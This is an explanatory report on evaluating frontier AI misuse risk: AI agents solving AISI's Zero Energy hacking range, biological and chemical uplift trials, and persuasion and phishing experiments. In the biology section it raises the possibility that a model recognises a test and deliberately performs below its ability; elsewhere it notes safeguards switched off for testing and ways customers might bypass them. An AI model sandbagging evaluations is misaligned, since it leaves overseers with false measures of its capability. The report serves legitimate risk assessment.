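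Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find a way in that the builders and reviewers had overlooked. On the earlier ranges, the testers knew that a solution existed, and the model had to rediscover it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth stopped early because of a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same year, failed every time.

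| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 55 million words. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed for a security professional, $168 would pay for less than three and a half hours of work.

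The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of about 75% would still do this about 3% of the time. Even a 75% rate would be far above the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved in April on a much less secure range.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The models also did things that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that can investigate an unfamiliar system can keep going when no existing attack program works.

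### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Zero Energy is also relevant to the threshold OpenAI set for "Critical" hacking ability in its own models. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

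OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". In preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch. Constantin reports that AISI thought its own results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

Zero Energy tests a complete attack on one network, so it fits the second route better than the first. It cannot show that a model can break into many real systems. How strongly it supports the Critical rating also depends on whether a hardened network counts as a hardened target when nobody is monitoring it.

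### How a range differs from a defended network

Zero Energy removed some of the limits of the earlier ranges and kept others:

| Condition | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Deliberately planted | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on individual machines |
| Defenders responding to an intrusion | None | None |
| Starting position | Access already gained | Network access without login details, but better than AISI intended |

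A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage that AISI had meant to include. The mistake does not invalidate the result, because real networks contain configuration mistakes too and attackers look for them. But the test cannot show whether the models would have got through the outward-facing machines.

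AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results therefore show what the models can do without them. If an ordinary customer asked for the same attack, the model might refuse, or the customer might have to bypass the safeguards. Safeguards offer less protection once a similarly capable open-weight model exists.

Several other conditions made the task easier than it would be in some real companies. Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked poorly in the simulation, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also limited to gaining administrative control. An attacker who has that control still has to steal data, disrupt operations or demand a ransom to do much damage, and may have to stay hidden while doing so.

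Some of the simplifications could have made the task harder. Zero Energy had no employees for an attacker to trick and no old, forgotten systems, both of which can make a real company easier to break into. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services. An attacker would face different obstacles in the cloud, and it is hard to say whether they would be greater. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

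The most important remaining limit of these tests is that no defenders respond to the attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing and stopping the intruder. An agent that never makes a technical mistake would then finish only 19% of its attacks (0.95^32). With a 2% chance at each step it would finish 52%, and with a 10% chance only 3%. An agent could therefore succeed every time on an unwatched simulated network and still have a low success rate against alert defenders.

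Attacks can still be profitable when success rates are low. If each attempt cost $168 and 19% succeeded, a success would cost about $870, or less if the interrupted attempts ended early. Most companies have far more than that to lose. As in Carlini's argument about phishing, an attacker who can't get into one company can try the next, provided failures don't lead to arrest.

Defenders also have to respond quickly, because an alarm does little good if nobody sees it until the office opens. A 15-hour run that starts at six in the evening finishes at about nine the next morning, and a five-hour run finishes before midnight.

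Defenders could use their own AI agents to respond at night, but none of these ranges had one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Carlini and colleagues argued that mistakes matter less to a criminal than to a hospital, which may be one reason.

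Zorz notes that AISI also did not measure marginal risk, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled team might also break into Zero Energy, perhaps faster. Even then, the models' low price matters because few criminals can hire such a team.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. However, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

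It was more pessimistic about weaker organisations. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. These judgements about real networks go beyond what the range results alone can show.

The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. KBY Technologies reports that this follows from AISI findings that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. The NCSC also told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. An organisation may have accepted a weakness because exploiting it took rare expertise, and a few hundred dollars may now buy enough of that expertise.

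Most of the NCSC's advice was familiar. It told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, replace those they cannot update, require stronger logins, keep tested backups and practise responding to an intrusion. It also wanted them to install updates on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. According to British figures cited by Murphy and Stone, most businesses had no policy of installing updates even within two weeks.

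Attackers can exploit that delay without the abilities shown on Zero Energy. A week before the result, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

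## Biology and chemistry: trials with people and laboratory tests

AISI could test hacking by letting a model attack a simulated network from start to finish. A biological or chemical attack also takes materials, equipment and people who can do laboratory work, so a model's answers show only part of the danger. Researchers therefore measure how much better people do with a model than without one.

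### How an uplift trial works

The usual design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet but no language model, and the treatment group can use both. Without random assignment, the more able people might choose to use the model, and their better results would look like an effect of the model.

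Both groups then do the same proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. They might answer questions about failed experiments, write a plan that nobody will follow, or work in a laboratory with harmless material. Experts score the results without knowing who had access to the model, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift.

The same result can look much larger as a ratio than as a difference. If 2% of people succeed without a model and 6% succeed with one, the success rate triples, but only four more people in a hundred succeed.

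A trial may also be too small to detect a real effect. "No significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced a gap as large as the one observed, so the model may still have helped. The smallest effect a trial can detect depends mostly on how many people take part and how much their scores vary.

### The trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND. Teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack, each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

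The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to work.

RAND's main comparison had only 12 teams, so it could have detected only a large effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points. The models would have had to raise scores by about 1.4 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Even that gain would have brought the average plan only to 4.9, which is still "problematic" on RAND's scale.

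The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two knew little about biology or language models and came last and third from last, despite having a model. The third, a team of language-model specialists, scored highest, although fewer experts scored its plan. Its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published papers. One of the two models in the trial refused many detailed questions, so the trial measured what that model did with its safeguards on rather than everything it could do.

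The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written research tasks in a session of up to five hours. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and neither gain was statistically significant.

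That last finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold can expect one false positive by luck, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each test. OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI itself noted that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm.

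OpenAI also said that its sample could reveal only very large effects. With 25 people in each group and a single comparison, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations. A gain that large would put the average person with a model above about three quarters of the people without one. If the researchers corrected for ten comparisons, the gain would have to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

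### Expert-level answers and precautionary safeguards

In 2025, models began to beat specialists on questions about practical laboratory work. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a correct answer must pick out all the true ones, so a guess has at best a one in 16 chance of being right. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not colleagues or language models. They answered about 22% correctly.

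In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of a later laboratory trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the best models' score as about 52%, more than twice the experts'.

Companies could no longer claim that a model was safe because it knew less than a specialist. The METR post argues that tests of knowledge alone had stopped being enough to assess the risk.

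Anthropic also tested whether its models helped novices with written planning tasks about biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4. The ratio is imprecise because such trials were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which includes tighter security against theft of the model and programs that block answers about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach to its ChatGPT agent, classifying it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without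 definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

With these decisions the companies shifted the burden of proof, adding safeguards unless they could show that a model was safe. But unnecessary safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists.

### Novices and experts at a computer

The largest gains have come from tasks that people do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions and tasks. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025 and compare the models' answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

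Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31%. Experts still did better than novices with models on a test of molecular biology.

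The comparison with experts favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models alone also often beat the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

Models gave novices no advantage on one long virology task, where they scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the task mainly required reading rather than searching for information. An omitted instruction and some refusals by models also affected the results. If they are right about the paper, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which a knowledgeable person could also do.

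A company trial has since found gains for specialists too. In the trial, described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

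Gupta and colleagues ran a larger planning trial at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had some technical education but were not specialists. One group had a model from the start, another never had one, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Experts who did not know which group each plan came from scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

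The plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, so expert-quality instructions did not reliably make a plan better than one participants could write with public sources. Their trial is one of the few uplift trials to include chemistry.

### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier public trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched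 off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus but did not involve a dangerous one. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so, and five of the 76 without. Both figures were far below what anyone had predicted:

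| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was large enough to detect the effect the researchers had assumed, but very few participants succeeded. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

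People with models did modestly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on that task. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without.

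After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect or doubling it. Gains as large as those found in computer-based tests look unlikely for novices in a laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025.

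### Why written scores and laboratory results diverge

A plan can earn most of the marks on a written test and still fail in the laboratory, because one wrong step may ruin an experiment. Suppose a procedure has three independent stages, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%. A model that raised the chance at each stage to 50% would raise the overall chance to only 12.5%. A written test that awards marks for each stage would show the improvement clearly, but a small laboratory trial might miss it.

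The users also differ, because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice has to realise that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Some of the information a novice needs is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it could show them a technique. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

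The models' own mistakes were another cause. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reread the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a planning decision that requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked.

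Twelve people completed that task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so hands-on work may have been less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who made the right decision may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift, although better advice would not necessarily improve a novice's technique.

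Trials can also underestimate what determined attackers could achieve. The METR post points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests as one explanation for a lower uplift result with Claude Opus 4.6. In other ways, the trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real attack. They supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, whereas a real attacker would have to arrange all of this alone.

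### Specialised biological and chemical models

Some of the relevant systems are strictly narrow. They predict how molecules behave, or design new molecules, proteins or genetic sequences. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes general models trained on biological data, specialised analysis software and parts of automated laboratories among these tools.

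The best-known warning about these tools, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022), predates ChatGPT. It showed that software for designing medicines could also design poisons. Within hours, the software proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. Someone would still have had to work out how to make each molecule, obtain the ingredients, and check that the prediction was right. The software made it easy to generate ideas for toxic molecules, but a lack of ideas had not been the main obstacle to chemical weapons.

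General-purpose models are beginning to do similar specialist work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to design biological sequences with a particular function, the model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants and reached the 90th on the prediction part of the test. Anthropic treated the result as a necessary but not sufficient early sign of a more dangerous level of ability. A design that scores well on a computer can still fail when someone makes it.

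An agent can also operate tools that its user does not understand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that scaffolds make a model more capable in biology too, by planning the work and running specialised tools. Many more people might therefore be able to use tools that once required a trained computational biologist.

Some developers withhold some information about their biological tools, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains how coding agents could make this withholding less effective by rebuilding a tool from its published description. AISI expects agents to get better at this and has built a test, ReproBAIT, to measure their progress.

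Automated laboratories could make it easier to turn a design into a product. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it. But people had built and configured the laboratory, and they prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some results. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner concludes that the work doesn't show that a novice could do something dangerous with such a laboratory, although the person making a request no longer has to supply all the expertise.

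### The dispute over tacit knowledge and materials

Whether these results are reassuring depends on what stops people from making biological weapons today. One side thinks information is rarely the main obstacle. OpenAI's participants easily found detailed dangerous material online, yet biological attacks remain very rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, about one in 5,800, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access and microbiology expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back.

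In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Hooker and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on language models and specialised tools and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. They concluded that the systems of the time did not pose an immediate risk. The best experimental evidence for this view came later from the Hong trial, in which about 95% of novices with leading models failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and supplies.

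The historical record is harder to interpret. Attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out, and a model would not change that. But Mouton and colleagues also mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted a biological attack and failed because it did not understand the organism it was using. A model might have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and that words can describe much of what makes a technical project succeed. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work to make a bomb. They also talked to three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a procedure for producing a virus. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated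 person to a biological weapon. But a novice may not be able to follow accurate guidance successfully, and the Hong trial found a large gap between the guidance newer models gave and what novices achieved with it.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but they think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems.

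Most of those students have teachers and equipment, so the numbers are weak evidence about someone working alone. The Hong trial is a better test. More than half the people without a model learned to grow cells in eight weeks, a task experts had expected novices to find difficult. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. Both results fit Jia and colleagues' distinction between learning a technique and making a whole procedure work.

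Models may also be less helpful with harder skills, such as choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to make that choice. The best two met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although tests with one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria were based on the laboratory's own decisions, so the score may penalise sensible alternatives. Still, an untrained attacker would depend on this kind of advice whenever an experiment failed.

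People who already have some training may therefore be a greater concern than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. They also have fewer skills left to learn. But there are fewer of them, and researchers have mostly tested them on written tasks. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

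Someone with better advice still has to obtain the materials. The trials reveal little about this obstacle because Hong and colleagues provided the materials and the other trials asked only for written answers. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, which together can turn a digital design into a physical product. If manufacturing services become easier to use, checks on buyers will matter more.

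Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help settle part of the dispute. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post recommends a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between.

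## Experiments on persuasion and fraud

In experiments on persuasion and fraud, researchers measure how often a model changes people's minds or gets them to click a link. The participants are the model's targets, whereas in the biology trials they used the model to attempt something difficult. These tests can come closer to the real act. In a phishing experiment, for example, researchers send real deceptive emails but steal nothing from the people who fall for them.

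### Conversations that change opinions

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received personal information about the participant. GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had this information. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were then 82% higher than in debates between two people.

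If 30% of participants would have moved towards a human opponent, an 82% rise in the odds brings the share to 44%. The estimated rise was imprecise, with a 95% range from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 had no personal information, the estimated rise was 21%, which could easily have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues concluded that personalisation was a serious concern, but the trial was too small to establish how much personalisation contributed.

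A far larger study found that personalisation hardly mattered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those who had a persuasive conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

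Model size mattered somewhat more, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The team also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, the persuasive effect of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. This supports one premise of the single-skill argument, because a small model became as persuasive as a frontier model without matching its general ability.

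Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

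The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce more than 25 factual claims in a short conversation may run out of true ones.

Some of the change lasted. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### Getting people to act

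*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether a model can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. The model spent about seven minutes urging each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address.

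The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, people were also 6.1 points more likely to give money they had earned for charity to the organisation behind the petition.

The setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The instruction to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

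Experiments that measure only opinions can therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters. But signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not extend to more demanding actions.

### Why the effect shrinks outside a paid study

The effect on an election depends on how many voters have such a conversation, how attentive they are, what the other side tells them, and how much of the effect lasts until polling day. Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, 5% of voters talk to it, and 40% of the effect survives until the vote. The average shift across all voters is 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If the opposing campaign reaches the same voters with an equally good chatbot, much of that may cancel out. Survey experiments avoid most of these losses because participants are paid to have the conversation, don't hear from the other side during the experiment,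 and usually give their opinion straight afterwards.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use with a single openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot with web search and other everyday features, and 3,160 registered American voters took part after using it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income during the final survey.

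Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a small shift in the opposite direction to a gain of nearly 4 points.

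One problem was that only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks, although the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. More divisive subjects would offer fewer openings, since abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

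Limited attention also weakened the covert persuasion. Among the people the chatbot did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions changed no more.

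Another reason is probably that the effect faded over time. It was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had in the week before it. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would run a greater risk of discovery.

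The experiment covers one issue and one restrained set of instructions. Velez and colleagues did not train their models to persuade, although the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found such training effective. But they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and opinions in a heated election would probably be harder to change. Even an effect of this size could matter in a very close vote.

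People may also bring up politics with a chatbot themselves, which would remove the need for an opening. This was still rare shortly before the 2026 American midterm elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures from late September showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote.

### Phishing trials

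A fraudster has an easier task than a political campaign, because one mistake by one person may be enough. In his argument about fraud, Carlini assumes that automation lowers the cost of an attempt much more than it lowers the chance of success. Phishing trials can test this assumption only up to the first click.

In the earliest trials, people wrote better phishing emails than models did. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes a test on 112 people in which the click rate was 37% for emails written by GPT-4 and 74% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for effective deception.

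By late 2024, the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about a target, wrote a profile and sent a tailored email. They recruited 101 people around universities and split them into four groups. The automated emails got 54% of their recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts. Letting a person correct the model's work raised the click rate only to 56%, and ordinary spam got 12%. An automated email cost about four cents, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes per target. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

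The tie between the model and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, which offered research jobs to students of any subject. The trial therefore compared emails that a model tailored to each recipient with a good mass email from the experts.

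Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made the missing comparison in a trial on 7,741 university employees. The trial was part of the university's security training, and the employees knew test emails might arrive. Small open-weight models running on a single graphics processor wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of them. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100, spending seven minutes on each email and using the same kind of public information.

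| Type of email | Clicks in the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the trial by Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored to each person by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by an expert for the whole group | 54% | – |
| Tailored to each person by an expert | – | 24.2% |

The expert's tailored emails worked more than twice as well as the models', but they cost far more. At three cents per email and a 10% click rate, each click cost about 30 cents with the models, while the expert had to do about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. Carlini's assumption therefore holds so far.

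Some of the near-tripling in click rates may come from who received the emails rather than from personalisation. Most generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, while all the personalised ones went to people with some public information. Generic emails sent to this second group had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, perhaps because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails.

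The risk added by a higher click rate depends on the number of recipients. Suppose an attacker needs only one click, and recipients decide independently. With ten recipients, raising the click rate from 4% to 10% increases the chance of at least one click from about a third to about two thirds. With 100 recipients, the chance is already 98% at the lower rate. Personalisation therefore adds most to the risk for small organisations and for people an attacker has singled out.

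In 2025, Heiding also worked with journalists to test phishing emails on older people. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that about 11% of the 108 American volunteers clicked on the emails, all written by chatbots. Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The trial shows that such emails can fool older people, but it had no human-written emails to compare them with. Each email went to only about a dozen people, too few to rank the chatbots.

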